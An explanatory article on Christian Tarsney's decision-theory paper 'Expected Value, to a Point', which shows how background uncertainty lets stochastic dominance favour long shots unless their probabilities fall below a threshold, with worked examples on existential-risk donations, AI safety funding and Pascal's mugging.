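# Tarsney's "Expected value, to a point": when background uncertainty supports maximizing expected value

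## The problem of tiny probabilities and Tarsney's answer

"Expected Value, to a Point" is a decision theory paper by Christian Tarsney, a philosopher at the University of Toronto. Donors and policymakers sometimes have to choose between a safe bet, which saves a life for certain, and a long shot, which has a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of lives but will almost surely achieve nothing. Tarsney asks when, if ever, a rational person who wants to do good has to take the long shot.

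The usual way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If every life counts the same and the long shot has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 500,000 lives, its expected value is half a life, which is less than the safe bet's expected value of one life. The two options tie if success saves a million lives, and at ten million the long shot is better, with an expected value of ten lives. If the chance of success is only one in a billion, the long shot has to save more than a billion lives to be better. In general, a probability p of saving N lives has a higher expected value than saving one life for certain whenever N is greater than 1/p, so for every p above zero, some payoff is large enough to favor the long shot.

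The numbers in real debates can be extreme. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who estimated in 2013 that a civilization descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If that estimate has a 1 percent chance of being correct, and someone can reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent collapse) by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, the expected gain is 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's own figure is lower, at 10²⁰, but that is still over ten billion times the number of people now alive. Anyone who maximizes expected value and accepts these inputs would have to put that tiny reduction in risk ahead of saving everyone on Earth from some lesser disaster.

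### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Bostrom (2009) had already illustrated the difficulty in a short dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, using a name that Eliezer Yudkowsky coined on the forum LessWrong. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him the next day, by magic, in extra days of happy life. Pascal maximizes expected utility, and his utility is the number of happy days, with no upper limit. He puts the probability that the mugger can and will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion days would make the exchange exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, or 10¹⁸, which makes the expected return 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

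Pascal names his probability before the mugger picks a payoff, so a lower probability would only have led the mugger to promise more. To keep his wallet, Pascal would need either a probability that shrinks at least as fast as the promises grow, or a limit on how much good a happy life can contain.

Fanaticism is philosophers' name for the general view behind Pascal's surrender, that one should give up any sure good, however large, for an arbitrarily small probability of a great enough good. Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks that value has no upper limit has to accept it. Suppose humanity could either guarantee hundreds of millions of years of peace and prosperity or take a gamble with a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of something better and otherwise the immediate end of all life on Earth. If the "something better" is good enough, the fanatic must gamble. Most people lean toward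 anti-fanaticism, the view that small enough probabilities deserve only limited weight, whatever the stakes. But an anti-fanatic who starts with the sure good can be offered a series of trades, each giving up a little probability for a vastly better prize. Each trade looks like an improvement, yet enough of them lead to the long shot, so the anti-fanatic has to refuse one somewhere along the way. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can satisfy the anti-fanatical intuitions in full generality without giving up one of three very plausible principles, one of which is that preferences should not run in a circle. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, goes further and accepts the fanatical view, partly because those who reject it can end up with rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt.

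Tarsney finds neither of the two standard arguments for maximizing expected value sufficient. The first is that, over an endless series of independent gambles, the probability that someone who maximizes expected value does better than someone who follows a different rule approaches certainty. But nobody faces an endless series, and a gamble with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success will very probably never succeed in any number of attempts a person could make.

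The second argument rests on theorems by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and by Leonard Savage. They showed that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules of coherence acts as if maximizing the expectation of some utility function. This is much weaker than showing that they maximize expected good, because the function need not rise in proportion to the good achieved. An agent might maximize the expected square root of lives saved. For that agent, saving one life for certain has a utility of 1, and a 5 percent chance of saving 100 lives has an expected utility of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The agent therefore prefers to save the one life, although the gamble saves five lives on average. Another agent might use a function that levels off, and so ignore the mugger.

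This freedom lets people avoid fanaticism, but it also lets them reject options that seem obviously better. As Tarsney points out, the coherence rules do not require anyone to prefer a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51 percent chance of saving 10. They do not even require anyone to prefer saving 1,000 lives for sure to a 1 percent chance of saving 1,001. Some decision theorists would answer that attitudes to risk with human lives are a matter for ethics, not decision theory. Perhaps so, but then ethicists still have to supply the missing principle. Tarsney wants a principle that requires the obvious choices in ordinary cases and leaves people free to refuse the mugger.

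### Stochastic dominance

The candidate solution is a very modest rule, that a rational agent prefers an option that stochastically dominates the alternative. One prospect (an option seen as a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities) stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In symbols, A dominates B if P(A ≥ v) is at least as great as P(B ≥ v) for every value v, and strictly greater for at least one.

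Take two rescue plans whose results depend on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 lives saved | 5 lives saved |
| Option B | 4 lives saved | 9 lives saved |

Option A dominates B, even though B does better on tails, because A offers at least as good a chance of saving at least any given number of lives, and for some numbers a better one. Both options are certain to save at least four lives, and both have a 50 percent chance of saving at least nine. But A is certain to save at least five, while B has only a 50 percent chance of doing so, and A has a 50 percent chance of saving ten, which B cannot do.

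That is also the best argument for the rule. If someone proposes choosing B because it might save nine lives, we can reply that A is just as likely to save nine or more, and the same reply works for any other number. We can also swap B's two results, so that it saves nine lives on heads and four on tails. The coin is fair, so the swap changes none of B's probabilities, and now A saves more lives than B whichever way the coin lands. Anyone who still preferred B would have to care which face of the coin brings which result.

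People with very different views about decision theory can accept this principle. Those who maximize expected value accept it, as do those who maximize expected utility with any function that assigns more utility to more value, including the square-root agent and the agent whose utility levels off. One prospect dominates another exactly when all such agents, cautious or bold, rank it higher. The rules that conflict with the principle are mostly crude, such as ignoring every outcome whose probability falls below some cutoff. A person following that rule would be indifferent between saving one life for certain and saving one life for certain with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving a second. That indifference is hard to defend when the extra chance has no downside.

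The breadth of this agreement is also the rule's weakness, because stochastic dominance by itself seems to put no limits on how cautious or reckless a person may be. In the earlier choice between saving one life for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten million, the safe bet is far more likely to save at least one life, but only the long shot can save two or more, so neither dominates. The same is true of every choice between a certain gain and an uncertain larger one, even when the gamble is absurd, such as giving up 1,000 lives saved for sure for a 1 percent chance of saving 1,001.

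### What background uncertainty adds

Tarsney found that the rule has much more force when the comparison includes the whole world. A donor's choice affects only a small part of it. The rest includes past people and animals, any life on distant planets, and everyone in the present and future whom the donation will not affect. On an additive theory of value, a world's value is the sum of the value in each life, all counted equally, so the total includes these lives as well as the ones the donor might save. Nobody knows how much value the unaffected lives contain, and for past animals it is hard to say even whether their lives were good or bad on balance. Uncertainty about the amount of value in the parts of the world that a choice does not affect is called background uncertainty.

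Viewed in isolation, the safe bet has the advantage of guaranteeing that one life is saved. But the background value of the world might be billions of lives better or worse than anyone's best guess, so saving one life doesn't ensure that the world reaches any particular total. It slightly raises the chance of reaching each possible total, and so does the long shot. If the long shot has the higher expected value, and the background is spread out enough and has heavy enough tails (its extreme values are not too improbable), then the long shot raises the chance of reaching every total by more, and so dominates the safe bet. The square-root agent and the agent whose utility levels off must then choose the long shot too, provided that they apply their utility functions to the value of the whole world.

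Tarsney proves this first half of the thesis as one of two theorems. The other half is that, for any given amount of background uncertainty, an option cannot dominate if its advantage in expected value rests on small enough probabilities of extreme payoffs. When the probabilities are that small, a larger payoff makes no difference, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

Below the threshold, stochastic dominance no longer requires choosing the long shot, but it doesn't forbid it either. An option never stochastically dominates a rival with a higher expected value, so the safe bet cannot dominate the long shot. Tarsney thinks this matches what most people believe about such cases, namely that gambling on a vanishingly small chance of an astronomical good is "rationally optional".

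The result applies most directly to people who care, at least in part, about the total amount of value in the world. Someone who cares only about the people a choice affects has much less background to be uncertain about, so the argument may not apply to them. Tarsney also grants that the conclusion sounds implausible at first, since it makes the right choice between two charities depend on one's ignorance of matters that neither charity can influence.

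### From "Exceeding Expectations" to "Expected Value, to a Point"

The argument has circulated since June 2018, when Tarsney presented it at conferences in York and Lyon under the title "Can First-Order Stochastic Dominance Constrain Risk Attitudes?" Tarsney posted a draft on the preprint server arXiv that July, and by August 2020 it had reached its eighth version, titled "Exceeding Expectations: Stochastic Dominance as a General Decision Theory". Tarsney's *Exceeding expectations* (2020) is also Working Paper No. 3-2020 of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research center where Tarsney then worked.

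Tarsney was using the present title by March 2023, when he gave a workshop talk under it. His CV, updated on August 8, 2025 (Tarsney 2025), lists the paper as forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, as does his University of Toronto faculty page, *Christian Tarsney*. His short book *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) credits the two theorems to a 2025 work of his. That work is almost certainly this paper, so 2025 is the best date to give it.

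The central theorems have stayed essentially the same, but Tarsney's claims based on them have become more modest. In the 2020 version, he treats stochastic dominance as a possible replacement for expected value. It would serve as a complete criterion of rational choice, and it also better handles infinite payoffs and games whose expected value is infinite or undefined. He offers two fallback positions for readers who won't go that far, one of which is to add the result to standard decision theory. The later title drops the phrase "general decision theory" and refers to moral decision-making.

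In the book, stochastic dominance is one requirement among several, and Tarsney combines it with permissivism, the view that rationality allows a range of attitudes to tiny probabilities and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and anti-fanaticism. If stochastic dominance were the only requirement, every option that nothing dominates would be permissible. In the book, other principles still apply below the threshold, and they can rule out some patterns of preference that dominance alone would allow. The 2020 version compares options by "choiceworthiness", the overall strength of the reasons for choosing them, while the book uses the term "value". Section 8.3 of the book applies the argument to a donor with $3,500 to spend on either public health or the prevention of human extinction.

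## How to test whether one option dominates another

The first step in testing for dominance is to separate the foreground, the value that depends on the choice, from the background. Each option has its own possible foreground gains and probabilities, but all options share one probability distribution for the background. In Tarsney's example, a young person choosing a fund for her retirement savings cares only about her net worth on the day she retires. The foreground is what her new shares will be worth that day, and the background is the value of everything else she owns.

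The next step is to check that the background is independent of the foreground. The probabilities of the background values must be the same whichever option is chosen and however it turns out. If the saver's other assets are in the same stock market as the fund, independence fails, because a good year for one is probably a good year for the other. The formulas below would then give wrong answers.

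The values of the foreground and background must also add up to the value of the whole. This mainly requires that two outcomes with the same background rank the same way whatever that background is. Value need not come in natural units. Adding the two parts turns each option into a probability distribution over total value. For a gamble with two possible results, that distribution is the sum of two copies of the background curve, each shifted by the size of its result and scaled by its probability.

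The last step is to compare, for every level of value, the two options' chances of producing a total at least that high. This comparison is unnecessary if one option's foreground prospect already dominates the other's, because adding an independent background never undoes that dominance. Otherwise, only the option with the higher expected value can dominate, and the test matters when that option is less likely to deliver some modest gain, as a long shot always is.

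### The condition for a safe bet and a long shot

Suppose the safe bet adds s for certain, while the long shot adds a larger amount V with probability p and otherwise nothing. Let F(x) be the probability that the background value is at most x, and assume this value has a continuous distribution, so each exact value has probability zero.

With the safe bet, the total reaches x whenever the background is at least x − s, which has probability 1 − F(x−s). With the long shot, there is a probability of 1 − p that the background has to reach x unaided, and a probability of p that it only has to reach x − V. The chance of reaching x is therefore (1−p)[1 − F(x)] + p[1 − F(x−V)]. It helps to write both results as the chance of reaching x unaided plus whatever the option adds:

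- Safe bet: [1 − F(x)] + [F(x) − F(x−s)]
- Long shot: [1 − F(x)] + p[F(x) − F(x−V)]

The first term is the same in both and cancels. So the long shot dominates if, for every x,

**p[F(x) − F(x−V)] ≥ F(x) − F(x−s)**

with a strict inequality for at least one x. Tarsney uses the same condition, written with integrals, in a note to the 2020 version.

The right side is the probability that the background falls short of x by no more than s, so that the safe gain covers the shortfall. The left side is the probability that the background falls short by no more than V and the gamble also pays off. The gamble can cover much larger shortfalls, but it pays off only with probability p.

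Dividing one side by the other gives the smallest p that satisfies the inequality. It is the largest value of the ratio [F(x) − F(x−s)] / [F(x) − F(x−V)] over all x, or the ratio's least upper bound if it has no largest value. Shifting the whole background distribution up or down doesn't change this p. A donor therefore needs to know how uncertain the world's value is and what shape that uncertainty has, but not whether the world is good or bad on balance.

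### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Tarsney's. The background follows a Laplace distribution with a scale b of 1,000 lives. Its density peaks in the middle and falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for every 1,000 lives away from the middle in either direction. The safe bet saves one life, so s = 1.

If the center is at zero, then F(x) = ½e^(x/b) for every x below it. The chance that the background lies within s below x is then F(x)(1 − e^(−s/b)), and the same formula with V in place of s gives the chance that it lies within V. F(x) cancels from the ratio, so the long shot needs the same probability at every level below the center:

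**least p = (1 − e^(−s/b)) / (1 − e^(−V/b))**

Above the center it needs less, so this is the answer for the whole range.

| Lives saved if the long shot succeeds (V) | Least p to match the safe bet's expected value | Least p for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.05% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

When the prize is small compared with the spread of the background, the probability needed for dominance is only slightly higher than the probability needed for greater expected value. A 2 percent chance of saving 100 lives dominates saving one for certain, so even a very cautious agent who cares about the total has to take it. As the prize V grows, the required probability falls, but only to about 0.1 percent. Once V reaches 10,000, success already makes up almost any shortfall that the background is likely to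 have, so a larger prize barely lowers the required probability. A 0.01 percent chance of saving a million lives therefore does not dominate saving one for certain, even though its expected value is 100 lives.

Tarsney gives a harsher example, comparing doing nothing with a gamble that has a 50 percent chance of causing one death. The background is again a Laplace distribution, this time with 95 percent of its probability within 500 lives of the center. If the gamble's good outcome is two lives saved, the gamble has positive expected value when the probability of that outcome is above 25 percent, and it dominates doing nothing when the probability is above about 25.2 percent. If the good outcome is 2,000 lives saved, the two thresholds are 0.025 percent and about 0.3 percent, so dominance requires about twelve times the probability that a positive expected value does.

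### The Sufficiency Theorem

Tarsney's two theorems extend these results to other options and backgrounds. Both assume that each option has a finite number of possible foreground payoffs, all of them finite, and that the background has a probability density β, is independent of the foreground, and adds to it. (An earlier version of the paper, from September 2019, has the same theorems under the names Upper Bound and Lower Bound.)

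For two options A and B, let D(x) be the probability that A's foreground payoff is at least x, minus the same probability for B. D is positive where A is more likely to pay at least x, and negative where B is. Let U be the area under the positive part of D, and W the area of the negative part. U measures the upside of choosing A and W the downside, and U − W is exactly A's advantage in expected value. For example, if A is a long shot that pays V with probability p and otherwise nothing, and B is a safe bet that pays s, then D equals −(1−p) between 0 and s and p between s and V. So U = p(V−s), W = (1−p)s, and U − W = pV − s.

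The remaining quantity is r, which measures how unevenly the background probability is spread. It is the largest ratio between the values of β at any two points closer together than the lowest and highest x at which D is not zero. The distance between those two x values is usually the gap between the worst and best foreground payoffs.

**Sufficiency Theorem: if U/W > r, then A stochastically dominates B.**

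The proof starts from how much choosing A over B changes the chance of reaching a total v. This change is ∫β(x)D(v−x)dx, a sum of A's advantages and disadvantages weighted by the background density. If the density were flat over the relevant stretch, all the weights would be equal, and the change would be positive whenever A had the higher expected value. Real densities are not flat, so at some levels the downside may get more weight than the upside, but never more than r times as much. So if the upside is more than r times as large as the downside, choosing A raises the chance of reaching v, whatever v is.

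In the worked example with V = 100, r is e^0.1, or about 1.105, and the theorem establishes dominance for any p above 1.10 percent, which is close to the exact threshold of 1.05 percent. But with V = 1,000,000, r is e^1000 and the theorem is useless, even though dominance in fact begins at 0.1 percent.

The theorem's more important implication concerns wide backgrounds. Tarsney says a background has "large tails" if the proportional rate at which its density changes, |β′(x)|/β(x), never exceeds some finite limit. In that case r is finite for any pair of options. Widening the background without changing its shape brings r down toward 1, while U/W stays the same. Since U/W is above 1 whenever A has the higher expected value, A will dominate B once the background is wide enough, however small A's advantage in expected value. The background need not be enormous. Tarsney calculates that r is about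 1.15 for a Laplace distribution whose interquartile range (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles) is ten times the range of the foreground payoffs, so an upside 16 percent larger than the downside is enough.

### The Necessity Theorem

For any given pair of options, stretching the background enough makes the one with higher expected value dominate. If the background stays fixed and the options become more extreme, a different limit applies.

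By the Necessity Theorem, if A stochastically dominates B, then the maximum of D(x) is greater than the maximum over all x of ∫D⁻(x−y)β(y)dy, where D⁻ is the absolute value of D where D is negative and zero elsewhere.

The left side is the most by which A raises the chance of reaching any level of foreground payoff. The right side is the most by which A's disadvantages, taken alone, lower the chance of reaching any level of total value. The inequality must hold for A to dominate because A's advantages can add only a limited amount to the chance of reaching a given total. That amount is a weighted average of the positive part of D, with weights that sum to 1, so it cannot exceed the largest value of D, which is the left side. If A's disadvantages lower the chance of reaching even one total by more than this, A's advantages cannot make up the difference, and dominance fails.

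For a long shot against a safe bet, the maximum of D is p, so the condition becomes p > (1−p)q, where q is the largest background probability of any interval of length s. The condition does not depend on V, because a bigger prize extends the range of levels over which the long shot has an advantage but leaves the advantage at each level at p. In the worked example q is about 0.05 percent, so a long shot with a smaller chance of success cannot dominate the safe bet, however large the prize. Meeting the condition does not guarantee dominance, which required a chance of about 0.1 percent in the example.

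A wider background spreads its probability more thinly, which lowers both q and the threshold. When the interquartile range is much larger than s, Tarsney finds that s divided by the interquartile range is usually within a factor of about two of the theorem's threshold. For a sure gain of 10 lives and an interquartile range of a billion, this estimate is 10⁻⁸. In the worked example, the range is 1,386 lives and the estimate is 0.07 percent, which lies between the theorem's limit and the exact answer.

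This threshold depends on the size of the sure gain and on the background uncertainty, so it varies from one choice to the next, unlike a rule that ignores all outcomes below some fixed probability. It also applies to the combined probability of the extreme payoffs, so describing one unlikely success as a thousand separate successes, each a thousandth as likely, doesn't change the answer.

### Why the tails matter

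A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, does not have large tails. Its density falls by a growing proportion with each step away from the center, so when x is low enough, almost all of the probability below x lies within s of x. If the background value is below x, the safe gain s is then almost certain to raise the total to x, and the enormous gain V can do hardly any better. The ratio [F(x) − F(x−s)] / [F(x) − F(x−V)] therefore approaches 1 as x falls without limit, and no p below 1 satisfies the condition at every x. With a normal background, a long shot never dominates a safe bet, however wide the distribution is.

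The condition can fail very far into the tail. Suppose the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 lives, and compare saving one life for certain with a 2 percent chance of saving 100. The long shot has the better chance of reaching any ordinary level of value, as it did with the Laplace background. The safe bet has the better chance only for levels more than about 16,000 lives below the mean, and the probability that the background is that bad is about 10⁻⁵⁸. Stochastic dominance allows no exceptions, so the long shot does not dominate. A verdict of "no dominance" may therefore depend entirely on the assumed shape of the far tail, and anyone who gets one should check where the condition fails.

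The Laplace distribution barely avoids the problem. Its density falls by the same proportion with each equal step away from the center, which makes its tails as light as large tails can be. Heavier tails don't necessarily make dominance easier. Tarsney repeats the two gambles that risk a death with a Cauchy distribution, which has far heavier tails, fitted to the same 95 percent interval. The thresholds rise from 25.2 to about 26 percent for the modest gamble and from 0.3 to about 0.95 percent for the extreme one. This is probably because a Cauchy distribution with that interval puts much more of its probability near the middle. Its interquartile range is about 79 lives, compared with 231 for the Laplace. Once the tails are heavy enough, the width of the middle can matter more than the weight of the tails.

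### Noise that fits the options

The economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz independently discovered the same phenomenon in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2020). They were considering people who choose between investments while facing risks they cannot insure against, such as losing a job or a fall in house prices. They prove that if two gambles have finite means and one mean is higher, adding some independent noise to both makes the gamble with the higher mean dominate the other. For any finite list of gambles with different means, adding the same noise to all of them can make each gamble dominate every gamble with a lower mean.

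Their noise can be almost normally distributed. For a gamble that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, compared with not gambling, they construct a suitable noise with a standard deviation of $3,525. About 98.6 percent of the time it is drawn from a normal distribution, and the remaining 1.4 percent of draws produce the thicker tails.

That small remainder is necessary, as Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz prove with an argument about the best possible outcomes. The mirror image of their argument applies to the safe bet and the long shot. Suppose an extremely cautious agent has utility −e^(−tw), where w is the total value of the world and t is a large number. The agent wants the expected value of e^(−tw) to be as small as possible. The safe bet multiplies this expected value by e^(−ts), and the long shot multiplies it by 1 − p + pe^(−tV), which is always more than 1 − p. If t is large enough,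 the safe bet's multiplier is smaller, so the agent prefers the safe bet, which could not happen if the long shot dominated. This calculation works for any t if the background is normal, but with a Laplace background the expected value becomes infinite once t reaches 1/b, so agents with t that large can't use it to rank the two options.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz's main theorem covers long shots with any probability above zero, but this is consistent with Tarsney's threshold. They start with two gambles and then construct noise to suit them, using wider noise for a more extreme long shot. Tarsney's donor cannot choose her background uncertainty. Her evidence about the world determines it before she looks at her options, so the uncertainty may be too narrow for some of them.

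In one result, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz choose the noise before the gambles. Given a limit on the size of the payoffs and a minimum difference between the means, they construct a single noise distribution that makes the gamble with the higher mean dominate in every pair within those bounds. If all payoffs lie between −$10 and $10 and the means differ by at least $1, a standard deviation of $3,000 is enough. The guarantee doesn't cover Pascal's mugging, because the mugger can always promise a prize above the limit.

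## Putting numbers into the test: existential risk, AI and Pascal's mugging

To apply the test to a real donation, a donor has to estimate how uncertain she is about the value of everything her money will not affect. If the long shot's prize is much larger than the spread of that background value, she needs to estimate only the background's interquartile range. The long shot then dominates if its chance of success is greater than roughly the sure gain divided by that range. Tarsney measures the gain and the range in life equivalents, each worth one typical present-day human life.

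### How uncertain the background is

In the book, Tarsney bases his estimate on past lives. Roughly 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, but nobody knows the exact number, how good their lives were on average, or even whether that average was positive. Counting only humans, he gets an interquartile range of at least 10⁹ life equivalents.

Counting animals makes the range much wider. The 2020 version puts the number of vertebrates that have ever lived at more than 10²¹, including more than 10¹⁸ mammals, and estimates of the animals alive today differ by several orders of magnitude. Tarsney gives an average vertebrate at least 0.01 percent of a human's weight, so 10²¹ vertebrates count for at least as much as 10¹⁷ humans. Uncertainty of a thousandth of a human-sized unit about their average welfare is then enough to produce a range of 10¹⁴. He takes 10¹⁴ life equivalents as a safe lower bound, which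 makes the threshold about 10⁻¹⁴ for each life forgone.

This figure depends heavily on how much weight the animals get. If a donor gives them none and considers only life on Earth, her range falls to about 10⁹ and her threshold rises by a factor of 100,000, to 10⁻⁹. Including life elsewhere could widen her range again, since nobody knows how large the universe is, how many planets have inhabitants, or how those inhabitants fare.

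The rule also assumes that the background has large tails. Tarsney argues that thin tails would require a person to be strangely confident that, far enough out, one total is vastly more probable than another that differs from it by a single life, with no evidence to tell them apart. He adds that someone who is unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates. Because the average has the heaviest tails among them, even a little credence in a heavy-tailed distribution is enough to give the background large tails.

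### What $3,500 can do

The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in January 2025 that its most cost-effective program, which supplies vitamin A, saves a life for about $3,500. Tarsney compares saving one life for certain with spending the same money on trying to prevent human extinction. The attempt to prevent extinction therefore needs a chance of success above about 10⁻¹⁴.

His cautious estimate of that chance starts from a forecasting study that Ezra Karger and colleagues published in 2023. The median "superforecaster", someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction before 2100, while the median expert on the risks gave 6 percent. Tarsney takes the lower figure and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in 2017 that $250 billion of biosecurity spending would remove at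 least 1 percent of the biotechnology risk. These inputs give a reduction in extinction risk of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ for $250 billion, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per dollar if every dollar reduces the risk equally. Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate, also from 2017, is that $100 billion could lower total extinction risk by one percentage point.

Because survival doesn't guarantee a vast future, Tarsney divides both results by 100. He thinks it would be too pessimistic to give humanity less than a 1 percent chance of realizing most of its potential if it survives the century.

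| | Cautious estimate | Todd's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in extinction risk from $3,500 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chance of bringing about a vast future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
| Compared with a threshold of 10⁻¹⁴ | about 7 times too low | 350 times higher |

The two estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, but expected value alone would clearly favor the long shot on both. If a vast future means 10 billion lives per century for a billion years, or 10¹⁷ lives, the long shot is worth 140 lives even on the cautious estimate, while the safe bet is worth one. For the donor who counts only past humans, neither estimate reaches the threshold of 10⁻⁹.

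Tarsney still thinks risk reduction would very likely dominate in a careful analysis. He regards 10¹⁴ as a conservative figure for the background, and a wider background would lower the threshold. He also points out that a donor's probability should reflect her uncertainty about the estimates. If she gives Todd's estimate a 1 percent chance of being right, that alone adds 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ to her probability of success, which exceeds the threshold.

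Under the second argument, the verdict depends on the most optimistic estimate that the donor takes seriously, and Tarsney concedes that such estimates involve a lot of guesswork. If she also assigns another 1 percent probability to the money raising the risk by as much as Todd thinks it lowers it, the two contributions cancel, so she needs a net increase in the probability of a vast future.

### The deadly pathogen

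Tarsney contrasts the donation with a much stranger way to reduce the risk. It is barely possible that you are carrying a new pathogen without symptoms, and that humanity's survival depends on whether you infect someone. Someone who maximizes expected value and thinks human survival is worth 10⁵² lives might have to give up restaurants and concerts and wear full protective equipment to work every day. Tarsney thinks these precautions are unlikely to raise the probability of survival by 10⁻¹⁴ for each life equivalent sacrificed. If so, stochastic dominance doesn't require them, however valuable the future is.

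He gives no figures for this case, but a rough calculation suggests that lifelong precautions may fall only slightly short of the threshold. Suppose they take away a tenth of a life's value, which puts the threshold at 10⁻¹⁵. The cautious inputs above imply a 0.1 percent chance of extinction through biotechnology this century. If such an outbreak would start with one person out of roughly 10¹⁰, each person has about a 10⁻¹³ chance of starting it. Dividing by 100 for the chance of a vast future gives 10⁻¹⁵, the same as the threshold. The precautions fail the test only because they probably wouldn't stop the outbreak. If they would stop it one time in ten, the probability is 10⁻¹⁶, which is ten times too low. A background ten times wider would lower the threshold to 10⁻¹⁶ as well.

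### Risks from AI

The same steps apply to the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, but they require an estimate of how much an additional dollar of AI safety work reduces that risk, and no credible estimate exists. A catastrophe that doesn't happen leaves little evidence of what prevented it, so nobody can measure the effect the way GiveWell measures lives saved.

A donor can still work backward from the threshold. With the same 1 percent chance of a vast future, her $3,500 has to reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 10⁻¹². The share of the risk this represents depends on the baseline probability of catastrophe, and estimates of that vary widely. Tarsney cites estimates for all causes together that range from the superforecasters' 1 percent to Toby Ord's one in six and Martin Rees's 50 percent. None of these is specific to AI, and the latest is from 2023, so the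 table uses three round numbers. Its last column uses the cautious biosecurity rate, at which $250 billion removes 1 percent of the risk.

| Baseline AI risk | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove | Chance of a vast future from $3,500 at the biosecurity rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0003% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1% | 0.003% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

If the baseline is 10 percent, AI safety work passes the test even at the cautious biosecurity rate, and if the baseline is 1 percent, it is roughly at the threshold. These requirements are low, but AI safety work has not been shown to meet them, because the biosecurity rate may not apply to AI. A grant that also speeds up the development of dangerous systems could even do more harm than good.

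A high baseline risk helps the case only because removing a given share of a larger risk removes more probability. It doesn't show whether a particular donor can remove any of that risk. It also doesn't change the threshold much. If humanity has a substantial chance of a vast future whatever the donor does, the same kind of calculation with a Laplace background gives a threshold lower by a factor of two at most.

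For a government, the probabilities need not be tiny. On Todd's estimate for all extinction risks, spending $100 billion would reduce the risk by one percentage point, and so have a 1 in 10,000 chance of bringing about a vast future. At $3,500 per life, the same money could save about 29 million people, which puts the threshold near 3 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of a vast future exceeds that threshold by a factor of 350, as it does for the small donor, because both the probability and the sure gain are proportional to spending. But 1 in 10,000 is an ordinary probability in public policy, and few people would call a government fanatical for acting on it.

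### The mugger's offer

Tarsney lists Pascal's mugging among the gambles that people may often decline. Whether Pascal may decline depends on the threshold, which depends on what the wallet is worth. Tarsney doesn't put a number on it, so the calculation that follows is not his.

In Bostrom's dialogue, the wallet is worth one happy day, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ life equivalents if a typical life lasts 25,000 days. Dividing by a background range of 10¹⁴ gives a threshold of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Pascal assigns a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to the mugger delivering, which is about 250 times the threshold.

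The promised 10¹⁸ days amount to 4 × 10¹³ life equivalents. This is less than the range of the background, so the exact formula for a Laplace background is a better guide than the simple rule. The formula gives a probability threshold of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for this promise and 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ for an unlimited one. Pascal's probability is well above both. He would have to pay even for a much smaller promise, because paying dominates once the mugger offers about 0.3 percent more than the 10¹⁶ days that would make the exchange fair.

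So if Pascal cares about the total value of the world, and his only options are to pay or to keep the wallet for his own enjoyment, he has to pay. The sure gain he gives up by paying is only one day, which is so small compared with the uncertainty about past animals that dominance agrees with expected value even at extraordinarily low probabilities.

Under Tarsney's argument, people who are skeptical enough can still refuse the mugger. The probability they give to his promise only has to drop below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ and stay there, however much he promises. Pascal's own odds are too high for the argument to excuse him from paying. Tarsney's general reply to such results, in the 2020 version, is that if some gambles with intuitively tiny probabilities turn out to be dominant, we should conclude that the case for taking them is better than we had realized.

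Bostrom's Pascal values his own happy days. If he cares about nothing else, his background uncertainty is only about the rest of his own life. If its interquartile range is 10,000 happy days, the probability threshold is about 1 in 10,000, so he can keep his wallet for this reason too.

An impartial Pascal may also have a better use for the money. If his wallet holds $100, then on the cautious estimate, donating it to biosecurity has a 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ chance of bringing about a vast future. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, the donation's expected value is four lives, compared with 100 days for the mugger's offer. Paying the mugger therefore cannot dominate donating, so Pascal may donate instead. This is unlikely to reassure people who object to long shots, since the donation is one too.

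### When the prize and the background share an uncertainty

All these calculations rely on the independence that Tarsney builds into the definition of background uncertainty. But the 10¹⁴ figure comes largely from uncertainty about how much animal lives are worth, and the value of a vast future may depend on the same questions. Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, for instance, are digital, and a donor who doubts that digital minds can be conscious may hold a general theory of consciousness that also affects how she counts fish, insects and aliens.

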